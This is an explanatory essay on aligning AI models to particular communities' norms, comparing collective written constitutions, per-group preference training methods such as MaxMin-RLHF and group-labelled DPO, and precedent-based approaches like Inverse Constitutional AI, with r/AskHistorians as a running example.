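The researchers asked a random sample of Americans, who share few customs, about a general-purpose chatbot. Most participants agreed on most statements, perhaps because the question was so broad. One of their principles favours "clear and concise answers", which is nearly the opposite of what r/AskHistorians requires. A moderator of that forum could sincerely vote for concise answers from a chatbot and still remove a concise answer from the forum.

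Group-aware consensus would not have protected the forum's customs either. It gives extra weight to a minority only if the software recognises that minority as a group, and a sample of 1,002 adults would contain few r/AskHistorians contributors, if any. A national survey also can't show how members of a community would react to being outvoted. Caputo points out that the chosen principles always govern the model, even when the user disagrees with them. Forum members who lost a vote would see the consequences every day, in a place they had chosen for its norms, and might leave.

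### Does filtering leave only bland principles?

Some of the public principles are too vague to be much use to a judge model, such as those that tell it to choose the response that has "the most good qualities" or is "most acceptable". Others are more specific, like those on resisting users who pretend the rules don't count or on encouraging people to consult other sources.

One statement left out of the constitution would have put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and another would have put personal responsibility and liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither had enough support across the two groups, so the constitution left that choice to the model. Huang and colleagues also left the model to balance any principles that conflict. OpenAI, however, thinks explicit rules are most needed for choices between values.

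In four Polis consultations, one on ride-hailing in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria, ambiguous statements were not significantly more likely to win support from both opinion groups. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) report this result in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, which tested the common suspicion that vague statements win because everyone can read their own meaning into them. The paper measures ambiguity by how much raters disagree about what a statement would permit or prohibit in particular cases. It also examines an experiment in which an AI system drafted common positions for small groups of British participants. When a group had started out divided, more ambiguous drafts drew fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more lukewarm ones, while the amount of disagreement hardly changed.

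The raters in both analyses were language models playing different stakeholders. Dong and colleagues compared the models' ratings with people's in only one subject, where the correlation was moderate (0.48). They also cannot rule out other explanations for the pattern. Their results still suggest that vagueness is not a reliable way to pass the filter.

But a principle can be clear and still be bland. Almost any community would accept "Choose the response that least endorses torture, slavery, or cruelty," so a model learns nothing from it about a particular community. Whether filtering leaves bland principles probably depends on what the voters have in common. American adults share broad values, whereas members of r/AskHistorians share a demanding idea of what makes a good answer, so a principle requiring depth could easily pass the same filter there.

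The filter would still remove whatever the members disagree about. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026), which discusses national AI models with Denmark as its example, proposes keeping such disagreements in the document. Each provision would be marked as settled, contested or underdetermined. A contested provision would have a main wording and at least one minority wording, with a record of who supports each and why. A disagreement would qualify only if it persists after informed discussion, comes from an identifiable group, and is about values rather than facts. The same people would draft every wording, since a separate body might write the minority's version badly. Underdetermined provisions would deliberately leave a matter open, for example where the laws of different countries conflict.

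On r/AskHistorians, the main wording might be "give sources on request" and a minority wording "always give sources". A model could follow the main wording by default and offer the other as a setting, or explain both positions. Beltoft and colleagues have simulated the decision procedure but have not trained a model on such a constitution. They also warn that collecting suggestions from citizens does not give them power, which requires a body with authority to decide. The researchers kept that authority in the American experiment.

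### Three communities and their constitutions

When CIP announced the 2023 experiment, it hoped that communities around the world would use similar techniques to train models for their own cultures and needs. CIP later built tools for this and describes them in *Community Models*. Community members propose principles and vote on them in Polis, and only principles with high support in every opinion group enter the constitution.

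The tools use the constitution at inference time, when the model is answering a question, instead of training the model on it. For each question, the model:

1. analyses the question against the constitution;
2. drafts an answer;
3. evaluates the draft against the principles;
4. revises the answer before showing it to the user.

The last three steps resemble the first stage of Constitutional AI, but here the model repeats them for every question, so a change to the constitution takes effect without retraining.

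CIP worked with several communities and describes three. Sri Lankan journalists who cover technology policy wanted a model fluent in Sinhala, Tamil and English. Their constitution called for data protection in line with Sri Lankan law, knowledge of local government, and local examples to explain technical ideas. Nigerian digital influencers wanted help with privacy, misinformation and cultural respect. They asked for a model to point out ethical red lines, respect the country's varied cultural and religious norms, and recommend local solutions before outside ones.

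The most specific knowledge came from the Second Life Project, a community of people returning to society after long prison sentences. Its members knew that therapists employed by parole departments can tell parole agents what they hear, so ordinary advice to be open with a therapist can put someone at risk. In their constitution, they instructed the model to prioritise legal counsel over contact with a parole officer and to consider the psychological effects of long imprisonment.

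Suppose a man on parole asks whether he should tell his therapist that he missed a curfew. A general assistant might draft a reply encouraging honesty. After checking this draft against the constitution, the model should advise him to speak to a lawyer first, because the therapist may report to the parole department. CIP thinks panels of outside experts would probably not have identified this need. The example also weakens the criticism that such principles are bland, because this one passed the same kind of filter that produced "most acceptable" in the American experiment.

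All three communities finished their constitutions and deployed a model, but members often didn't use it much afterwards. CIP mainly attributes this to having offered them personal chatbots. Someone using a chatbot alone can tell it what they want, and today's leading models are good at adapting. CIP now sees more value in collective constitutions for systems that individuals cannot adjust, such as a school district's AI tutor or a hospital's system for prioritising patients. An assistant that answers questions publicly on a forum would be similar, since its answers would affect every member.

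Because use was low, the project produced little evidence from everyday use that the constitutions captured the communities' norms, though this doesn't prove that they failed to. CIP suggests that future projects compare a community's model side by side with an ordinary one on specific tasks.

CIP also found that people often think of abstract values before concrete needs. Members readily agree that a model should be fair or respectful, but find it much harder to describe such an answer or say where existing models fall short. CIP therefore recommends starting with questions that current models get wrong for the community. For r/AskHistorians, organisers could show members a fluent but shallow answer about Rome and ask what is wrong with it, instead of asking what they value in an answer.

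### Starting from answers instead of principles

OpenAI did something similar when it sought public input on its Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people who could read English, in 19 countries, with roughly a third of them in the United States. Without reading the Spec, each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec.

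The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is not a clean measure of support for the Spec, because some of the agreement may come from the human preference data that the ranking model had also learned from.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into rules. In one, a model proposed changes to the Spec and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that people would want an assistant to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method missed. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting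 some and deferring or rejecting others, but did not ask the participants whether the final wording reflected what they meant.

In January 2026, OpenAI researchers published a successor, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), that gave participants more of a role in the writing. It used criteria for individual prompts, which the same participants had written or rated on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. The full version keeps conflicting criteria. A shorter "core" version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues say it often reflects the participants' dominant views.

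One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full version, one criterion was to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include the Islamic context that explains why people there accept the practice. The core version drops both, and its criteria are a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality, and simple analogies. The dropped criterion about Islam comes closest to how a local community understands the practice.

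To test the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people, including some who had not taken part before, rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The full version matched the crowd's average ranking on 75% of pairs, and the core version on 76%. Cutting about 15 criteria to four therefore made almost no difference to how well they predicted the crowd's average preferences. But an average is a poor test of whether the shorter version still reflects minority views, and a local community would usually be a minority in a worldwide sample.

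## The case for per-group preference data: how it trains a model

Averaging causes the same problem in preference training. Training on pooled choices can erase a small community's preferences even though its members' choices are in the data, which is one reason to record who made each choice.

Advocates of per-group preference data also argue that choices reveal norms members have never put into words. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that applies voting theory to model training, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe that people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at describing it. A member of r/AskHistorians who could not define a good answer might still pick the better of two. Many communities also have little in writing to start from. Most of the 187 subreddits that Kumar and colleagues studied had no description of their norms.

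### How pooled training overrules a minority

Suppose community A supplies 70% of the preference pairs, and its members choose answer 1 over answer 2 in 90% of cases. Community B supplies the other 30%, and its members choose answer 1 in only 10% of cases. In the pooled data, answer 1 wins this share of comparisons:

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$$

The Bradley–Terry formula turns 66% into a reward gap of $\log(0.66/0.34)$, or about 0.66. Fitting each group separately would give gaps of about +2.2 for A and −2.2 for B. The pooled reward therefore understates A's preference and reverses B's.

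Reinforcement learning then turns this modest lean into a near-certainty. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the optimal model multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a reward gap of 0.66 multiplies the odds of answer 1 by about 760. A model that initially gave the two answers equally often would give answer 1 more than 99.8% of the time to members of both communities, even though 34% of the recorded choices favored answer 2.

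With more than two answers, pooling two communities' preferences can even favour an answer that neither likes best. Halpern and colleagues explain that, under ideal conditions, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by how often each would beat a randomly drawn alternative, which is the 18th-century voting rule called the Borda count. Suppose r/AskHistorians and r/History supply equal numbers of comparisons between an essay, a paragraph and a quip. The first forum likes the essay best and the second likes the quip best. Each prefers its favourite to the paragraph 60% of the time, and prefers the paragraph to the other forum's favourite 95% of the time. The paragraph then wins about 68% of its comparisons, and the essay and the quip each win about 41%, so pooled training ranks the paragraph first. Critics of the Borda count have long complained that it rewards bland options in this way.

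In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured how well a reward model predicts a group's choices as that group becomes a minority. They had GPT-4 play annotators from two groups with different tastes, and trained a single reward model on everyone's choices. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted 70% of one group's choices and 67% of the other's. When the first group was outnumbered two to one, accuracy on its choices fell to 49%, and at ten to one it fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. Most of the decline had therefore occurred by two to one. Accuracy for the majority rose to about 72%.

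They also prove that some loss is unavoidable. Their measure of loss is the difference between the reward a group would get from a model trained for it alone and the reward it gets from the pooled model. For group $u$, this difference is at least

$$C \, \epsilon_u \, (1 - \eta_u)$$

where $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the feedback, $\epsilon_u$ measures how distinctive its preferences are, and $C$ collects constants from the training set-up. The minimum loss grows as the group becomes smaller or more unusual. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but it applies only to a single reward that ignores who is asking.

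### Separate reward models and labelled prompts

The most direct remedy is to train a separate reward model for each group, minimising the usual Bradley–Terry loss over only that group's pairs. Community A can no longer outvote community B, because no reward model is trained on both communities' choices. But a small group may have few pairs, and its reward model has to use them to learn even the preferences that every group shares, such as wanting an answer that addresses the question.

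Developers can instead train one model on all the pairs and add the group's name $g$ to each prompt $x$. The loss stays the same, with $(g, x)$ in place of $x$. The model then learns the preferences the groups share from all of their data, and the name only has to account for their differences. The name also lets the model use what it has already learned about the group, which is useful if that information is accurate and harmful if it is a stereotype.

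If nobody recorded which group each person belongs to, developers can try to infer the groups from people's choices. Chakraborty and colleagues' method starts with several reward models, assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats. In a test with 60 simulated users from two groups, it sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. Prompts told the simulated users what to prefer, so the groups were unusually distinct. Real people might not divide so cleanly, and people who share a taste don't necessarily form a community.

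### Learning a new group from a few examples

A newly founded forum might have only a couple of dozen recorded choices. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, designed a method for this situation. They add a second, separate network to the language model and train it on many groups in turn. For each group, they show the network some answers with the group's preference scores and hide the scores of the rest. The network learns to predict the hidden scores by maximising

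$$\mathbb{E}_{g,m}\left[\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \log p_\theta\left(y_i^g \mid x_{1:n},\, y_{1:m}^g\right)\right]$$

where $x_i$ is a question with one possible answer, $y_i^g$ is group $g$'s score for it, and $m$ is the number of scores shown. By doing this over many groups, the network learns which preferences tend to go together. If a new forum's first examples reward footnotes and punish jokes, the network might predict that the forum also likes long answers, because other forums with those tastes did. It needs no retraining for the new group.

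Zhao and colleagues tested the method on opinion surveys covering 22 demographic groups in the United States and 14 countries. When the network was given 15 or 20 examples from a group it had not been trained on, its predictions were closer to the group's real answers than the next best method's, by an average of 7.1% for the American groups and 8.4% for the countries. Separate reward models trained on the same few examples did worse than the language model fine-tuned on them, probably because the reward models fitted the examples too closely.

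The 2023 models made worse predictions with the examples in the prompt than with no information about the group. Newer models seem to make better use of such material. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) found that models predicted a subreddit's preferences better from its raw conversations than from a model-written summary, and better from the summary than from basic facts about the forum. This favours examples over description, although the summaries were written by GPT-4o rather than the forums' own members.

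Zhao and colleagues used multiple-choice surveys, which record what share of Nigerians chose each option but not what Nigerians would want from a page-long answer on the same subject. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that others still need to test the method on longer answers.

### Training for the worst-served group

Adding a label does not guarantee that the model will learn a small group's preferences, because training still minimises the average loss over all pairs. A forum that supplies 1% of the pairs has little effect on that average. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, keep the group label in the prompt but change the objective to

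$$\min_\theta \max_g \mathcal{L}_g(\theta)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the average DPO loss on group $g$'s pairs. Training now tries to reduce the loss of whichever group the model serves worst. In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight, and increases the weight of groups with high losses. Suppose two forums start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.4 and 0.9. In a simplified version of the algorithm, with a step size of 1, it multiplies the weights by $e^{0.4}$ and $e^{0.9}$ and rescales them to 0.38 and 0.62. The next update then does more for the forum with the higher loss.

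Ramesh and colleagues trained a small model on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Compared with ordinary preference training, their method improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the differences between countries. In a separate test on artificial data, weighting each group to make up for its size helped less than their method, because some groups' preferences were harder to learn as well as rarer. They found no significant advantage for their method when groups were similar in size and difficulty. They also warn that concentrating on the worst-served group can lower average performance, and they offer a setting that lets developers balance that group's performance against the average.

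MaxMin-RLHF, the remedy that Chakraborty and colleagues propose, also looks after the worst-served group, but it trains a model that gives every group the same answers. The objective is

$$\max_\pi \min_u F_u(\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the language model and $F_u(\pi)$ is the average reward that group $u$'s reward model gives its answers, less the penalty for drift. Communities A and B want opposite things, so the best such model would give each answer half the time (if both groups' rewards are measured from the midpoint between the two answers). A model with a group label could give each community the answer it prefers. The developers also have to choose that midpoint or some other common scale, because adding a constant to all of one group's rewards leaves its preferences unchanged but can alter which group counts as worst served.

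The method works better when one answer can satisfy everyone. In an experiment with film reviews, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Pooled training produced long, positive reviews, while max-min training produced short, positive ones. In a larger experiment, where one group outnumbered the other ten to one, the pooled model's answers beat the starting model's only 45% of the time by the smaller group's standards. The max-min model's answers won 60% of the time, and they did slightly better with the larger group too. These figures come from GPT-4 judging answers to 50 prompts, so they are rough.

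*MPO* (2025) argues that balancing competing rewards makes training unstable and that max-min training requires several reward models. It proposes an alternative that needs less computation. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) lists all three of the named methods among current approaches and also addresses how to choose whose preferences to collect next.

### What happened on Reddit

In the 2024 ComPO study, Kumar and colleagues tested labelled prompts using 1,371,271 training pairs of comments from 187 subreddits. Just over half the pairs came from forums about gender and sexuality, and only 28,645 came from five history forums. The preferred comment in each pair had at least twice as many upvotes as the other and was posted later. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which is now long out of date, and put the subreddit's name before each question during both supervised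 fine-tuning and DPO.

Before training the language models, they trained reward models with and without the subreddit's name and measured how often each predicted which of two real comments users had preferred. They then compared the finished language models' answers, using GPT-4 to judge which would get more upvotes in the subreddit.

| Subject | Reward accuracy without name | Reward accuracy with name | Named model's wins over unnamed model | Wins with a wrong name over the right name |
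|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% | 55.0% | 46.1% |

Adding the subreddit's name improved the reward models' accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points, but the judge preferred the answers from the model given the name on every subject. When the researchers gave the model the name of a different, randomly chosen subreddit, its answers lost more often than they won. Adding the name during supervised fine-tuning alone made little difference on most subjects, so the benefit seems to depend on the preference pairs.

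Kumar and colleagues had three annotators judge answers to about 30 questions from each of eight subreddits. They preferred the named model's answer 46.5% of the time and the unnamed model's 37.1% of the time, and called the rest ties. The difference was largest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%. When a user there asked for reliable news sources, the unnamed model suggested CNN, the *New York Times* and the BBC, among others, while the named model suggested *Reason*, *National Review*, Bloomberg and Fox News. Results were mixed for r/AskHistorians and r/History, where the annotators rated the answers less favourably than GPT-4 did. Kumar and colleagues suspect that they had too little history data or too small a model.

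The human evidence also has weaknesses. The researchers could not recruit enough members of each subreddit, so they looked for Reddit users who resembled the members. Of these annotators, 58% used the subreddit at least occasionally, and the others browsed it for 5 to 10 minutes before annotating. They agreed only modestly (0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The named model also had fewer answers that at least one annotator marked as gibberish or repetitive (14.2%, compared with 18.8% for the unnamed model), which may explain part of its advantage.

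### Small gains in accuracy, visible changes in answers

A gain of about one point in accuracy looks too small to explain why a model would recommend different newspapers. One explanation is that the reward models could often infer the forum from the question, even without its name, because both comments in each test pair answered a question posted there. Kumar and colleagues found that the name helped the language model less when a classifier could guess the subreddit from the question. The test pairs also offered a much narrower choice than a model has when it writes its own answer. Both comments in a pair came from the same thread, so no pair compared an r/AskHistorians essay with an r/History quip.

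Overall accuracy also doesn't show where the improvement occurs. Suppose adding the name reverses the reward model's choice on only 4% of pairs, and the model is right on 65% of those pairs with the name and 35% without it. Overall accuracy rises by just 1.2 points, since the model's choices on the other 96% stay the same. But the 4% may be the questions on which the forums disagree most, such as which newspapers to trust.

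Finally, accuracy measures only whether the preferred comment scores higher, but training also depends on the size of the gap. With $\beta = 0.1$, changing the reward gap between two answers by 0.1 changes their relative odds by a factor of 2.7. Kumar and colleagues trained the language model with DPO instead of these reward models, but DPO has the same optimum, so the same calculation applies.

The changed answers may also come from a stereotype of the group rather than the preferences its members have shown, a risk that Wu and Bodhwani point out. A model could associate r/Conservative with Fox News without learning anything from the forum's votes. GPT-4 might have made the same association and rewarded answers that reflected it, which is a reason to give more weight to the human judgments, even though they came from so few people.

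### PRISM and the differences between people

Reddit users vote on comments that people wrote, mostly for other forum readers. Researchers have had to recruit participants to collect preferences about an assistant's answers. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries about their backgrounds and what they wanted from a language model. The participants then talked with 21 models about subjects of their choice, including controversial ones, and rated the answers from 1 to 100. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers, each linked to a participant's profile.

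Groups ranked the models differently. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. No model was most people's favourite. In the American sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's top choice when it appeared with three random others.

The choice of participants also affected who benefited. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 Americans choose a model for everyone. Compared with a representative group, a group of 100 white Americans tended to pick a model that was better for the population on average but worse for non-white Americans.

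What participants called important in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing particular answers. Advocates of preference data can also cite this finding, because if people cannot predict what will matter to them, a constitution based on their stated wishes may miss it. But Kirk and colleagues note that the models, the conversations or the design of the task may explain the weak correlation. Both measures also rely on what people reported about themselves, so comparing the survey with their actual choices would be a stronger test.

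PRISM would be of limited use to r/AskHistorians because Kirk and colleagues instructed the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, so participants could not show that they preferred an essay.

### Offering people answers that differ

This limitation affects preference data more generally, since people can choose only from the answers they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. One community might want a reply that draws on religious faith, and another might want a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, the data cannot show this difference, however many people from each community take part.

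The researchers, most of them at Meta, showed that this happens in practice. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose between answers selected to express different values. Within each country, preferences varied widely between traditional and secular values, and between security and self-expression. The 21 models the researchers tested were much more alike. Their English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers to the same prompt, on average only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values.

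Their remedy is to ask one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". This raised the figure for traditional values to 60%. They then tested whether models could learn each kind of value from PRISM's prompts. Models fine-tuned with PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, behaved much as they had before. Models fine-tuned with the deliberately varied answers beat their untuned versions in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. The test shows that varied answers make preferences learnable, but a judge model supplied those preferences, so it doesn't show that the resulting model satisfies any particular group of people.

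Zhang and colleagues used the same technique to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. PRISM has 27,172 comparisons. About two-thirds of the comparisons in Community Alignment are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure how much people disagree about them. For 44% of the comparisons, participants also explained their choice, so the data include some of the reasons that votes leave out.

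For a history forum, the candidates would have to differ in depth, sourcing and tone. Kumar and colleagues' data vary less in these ways than they could have, because of the limit on differences in length.

More recent work suggests that models can learn group preferences from less data, but still predict most communities' preferences poorly. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, improved reward models for minority preferences by up to 7 points, using PRISM and survey data from seven countries. Their method was up to 280% more data-efficient than fine-tuning on all the data. Lin and Wei tested 17 models on questions from 6,919 subreddits, asking which of about four comments each community had preferred. The best model was right 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, and models were less accurate on small subreddits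 than on popular ones. The strongest models they tested date from 2025, and today's would probably do better, but small communities still produce less text to learn from.

### Votes and demographic labels as stand-ins for norms

Critics object that none of these records captures a community's considered norms. Besides the problems with votes that the r/AskHistorians moderators complained of, Reddit publishes only the difference between upvotes and downvotes. A comment with 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes has the same score as one with 100 and 95, though two-thirds of voters approved of the first and voters split almost evenly on the second. Lin and Wei estimate the hidden totals from the approval rate of the whole post, which is better than using the score alone but still a guess. Even an accurate count would include votes from casual visitors.

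Demographic labels have a different weakness. People of the same age or nationality may share some experiences without sharing expectations about how to answer a question. The training data can also exaggerate what they share. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), which studies the side effects of aligning models to demographic groups, builds each preference pair with the group's most common survey answer as preferred and any other answer as rejected. If 45% of a group chose one option and 40% chose another, every pair that includes the second option would train the model to treat it as one the group rejects. Ramesh and colleagues built their country data in much the same way.

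People's choices can also conflict with what they would endorse on reflection. Kirk and colleagues mention participants who want models to seem human despite evidence that this can cause harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that a model trained on a forum's votes may reinforce the forum's prejudices and put off members who disagree. A model trained on members' votes will learn habits they are not proud of, which they could have left out of a constitution.

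Advocates can reply that these are faults in the records, and that a community could make better ones. Moderators and established contributors on r/AskHistorians could check the claims in a set of answers, then compare answers that differ in depth and sourcing. Their choices would reflect the forum's standards better than votes do, and they would not have to define those standards first. None of the experiments described here collected such data. Kumar and colleagues had difficulty finding members even to evaluate answers, which suggests that collecting it would take some effort.

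Community labels are also harder to get outside a forum. Every question on Reddit has one because the user posts it in a particular subreddit, but an assistant has to be told which community's norms to follow or guess. If it guesses from the user's age or country, it is relying on demographic labels again.

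## The case for combining written principles with examples

A third position is that a community should supply both written principles, which state the standard, and examples, which show how members apply it. The depth rule on r/AskHistorians, for example, doesn't specify how long an answer about the year of Honorius's death should be, but moderators' past decisions on short factual questions would help a model judge. Developers show the model each past case with the community's decision as guidance, and this pairing is called a precedent.

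### Deciding by rule and deciding by case

Caputo connects this position to an old debate about how judges decide. H. L. A. Hart, who doubted that rule-makers could settle future cases in advance, described two ways to communicate a standard, rules and precedents. Neither works well alone. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but someone has to decide whether it covers bicycles. Examples are hard to generalize from. A father who takes off his hat in church is showing his son how to behave, but the son can't tell from the act alone which parts to copy.

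Caputo compares Constitutional AI to legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's theory. Dworkin's ideal judge discards interpretations that don't fit past decisions, then chooses the remaining one that shows the law in its best moral light. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks judges should rely less on broad principles and more on analogies with decided cases. People who disagree about principles can often still agree about a case, which Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. For example, one moderator of r/AskHistorians might want depth because readers deserve to see the evidence, and another because short answers spread myths, but both would remove the answer about Honorius's chicken.

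The AI counterpart to Sunstein's theory is case-based reasoning, which researchers at the University of Washington developed with funding from OpenAI. They collected questions from the subreddit r/legaladvice and other sources. One question was about a mobile game company's legal strategy. Legal experts compared possible responses, from a refusal to specific advice, and discussed which facts would change their minds, such as many of the players being children. A language model then produced variations of each case with those facts changed, and members of the public judged responses to them. When Caputo described the method, the team had not yet used it to train a language model.

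These cases contain more information than preference pairs because the variations can show which change in the facts reverses a decision. Caputo likens all fine-tuning data to precedent, but the comparison with Sunstein is about case-based reasoning and is not a direct defence of training on preferences.

The strongest objection to relying on cases is that any two are alike in countless ways, and the cases themselves don't show which similarities matter. Suppose the moderators have removed the three-sentence answer with the chicken story. A model must now classify a three-sentence answer with two good sources and a six-paragraph answer that repeats the story. Each resembles the removed answer in one respect. More precedents would narrow the possibilities, but just ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 combinations. The Washington researchers asked experts which features mattered, but Caputo objects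 that this excludes the views of everyone else.

Sunstein replies that broad principles constrain a judge even less. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation in an opinion by Oliver Wendell Holmes, who cited similar cases but, in Sunstein's view, actually based his reasoning on the general welfare. Sunstein later conceded that judges need some principle to choose between analogies. The objection therefore defeats a method that uses only cases, but it supports adding written principles to them. A forum could state that it removes unsupported anecdotes whatever the length of the answer, which would specify the similarity the model should look for. The model would still have to decide what counts as support, so the combination reduces its discretion without removing it.

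Caputo proposes adding cases to the process that produced the public constitution for Anthropic's experiment. After participants choose a principle, a model would generate difficult cases for them to decide. If a case involved several principles, people who had chosen different ones would decide it, and any outcome they agreed on would become a fixed point for the model to reason from. Caputo also wants some principles to rank above others, to guide the model when they conflict.

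Nobody has tested this proposal as a whole, but asking participants to decide cases might have shown whether they meant the "least scary" principle to apply to fiction.

### Drafting principles from members' choices

A community can also start with its members' choices and use them to draft the text. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse the procedure of Constitutional AI. Their method looks for a short list of principles that would reproduce judgments people have already made. In symbols, it seeks

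$$\arg\max_c \; \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |c| \le n$$

where $c$ is a constitution of at most $n$ principles, $p_o$ are the original choices, and $p_M(c)$ are the choices that a language model $M$ makes when it follows $c$. Agreement is the percentage of choices that match.

The algorithm has five steps:

1. A language model reads each preference pair and proposes several principles that might explain the choice.
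2. The algorithm groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. The language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, recording whether it favours the first answer, favours the second or is irrelevant. The algorithm compares these verdicts with people's choices.
5. It discards principles that don't help or that rarely apply, ranks the rest by correct verdicts minus incorrect ones, and keeps the best.

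A model then receives the finished constitution and tries to reconstruct the original choices. When the researchers removed individual steps, performance fell most without the testing and filtering, so plausible explanations from a language model are not enough by themselves.

Suppose members of r/AskHistorians have judged 100 pairs. The principle "choose the answer that cites scholarship" applies to 40 of them and is right on 34, for a net score of 28. "Choose the longer answer" applies to 95 and is right on 57, for a net score of 19. "Reject answers that deny documented atrocities" applies to three and is right on all three, but the algorithm discards it because, by default, a principle must apply to at least 10% of the pairs. This threshold excludes principles that fit only a few odd cases, but it would also exclude rules against rare, serious offences. For example, r/History bans historical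 denialism, and its members would probably have to add that rule by hand.

Findeis and colleagues also tested whether a constitution could make a model act against its usual preferences. They reversed a set of human choices between model answers, so that the rejected answer became the preferred one. With constitutions drawn from 65 of these reversed choices, GPT-4o matched 66% of another 65 unseen choices, compared with 27% without a constitution. Given the same constitutions, the older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than guessing. A sufficiently capable model can therefore use a short text to apply an unfamiliar standard to new cases.

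### Norms or matters of style?

The researchers then applied the method to two groups in PRISM, the dataset of people from 75 countries rating model answers. Group A, people born in one region, ranked the model Mistral-7b higher than participants did overall. Group B, from another region, ranked Llama-2-7b lower. Each group's constitution reconstructed that group's choices better than the other group's constitution did, and better than a model with no constitution. Group A's principles favoured concise answers, while Group B's were more varied but often favoured more detailed descriptions.

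The way Findeis and colleagues selected the pairs weakens this as evidence of a regional difference. For Group A, they used 30 pairs in which someone had preferred Mistral-7b to another model, and for Group B, 80 pairs in which someone had rejected Llama-2-7b. Mistral-7b won every comparison in the first set, so a constitution could do well by describing how its answers differed from those of other models. People from elsewhere who preferred Mistral-7b might have produced the same constitution. The researchers also had too few pairs to set some aside for testing, so they tested the constitutions on the same pairs they had used to generate them. They considered this acceptable because they wanted to explain the data, not predict new choices.

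Group A's taste may be unusual, because across PRISM as a whole, a principle favouring overly long answers matched people's choices 57.7% of the time when it applied. But even if people in one region do like shorter answers, that may be only a matter of style. It would be a community norm if they also expected others to give short answers and disapproved of long ones. Participants rated answers in their own conversations, so their ratings don't show what they expected of others. A similar principle about detail is clearly a norm on r/AskHistorians, because moderators remove answers that break it and members overwhelmingly support the moderation.

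The same choices can also fit several constitutions equally well. Findeis and colleagues warn that a principle may match people's choices without being the reason for them. In three of six runs on unreversed preferences, their method produced principles that favoured verbose or redundant answers, though the people choosing probably had no such rule in mind. An extracted constitution is therefore better treated as a draft that people can edit. Members of a forum could strike out "choose the longer answer" and keep "choose the answer that cites scholarship", which they couldn't do with the internal numbers of a reward model.

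### Adding past decisions to written rules

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) directly tested whether precedents help a model apply written rules. It used two systems, Jev and Laya, that take ordinary text as input but output a choice, a probability or a score instead of a written reply. The main test used 12,742 comments from six large subreddits in PluRule, a benchmark that pairs each rule-breaking comment with a compliant one from the same discussion. For each comment, the systems had to select the rule it broke or select "none".

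In one condition, a system received only the subreddit's rules. In another, it also received five precedents, which were the most similar comments from the same subreddit and the decision on each. Both conditions offered every rule as a possible answer, so precedents could not appear to help just by shortening the list of options. In two further conditions, the researchers limited the options to the rules that appeared among the five precedents.

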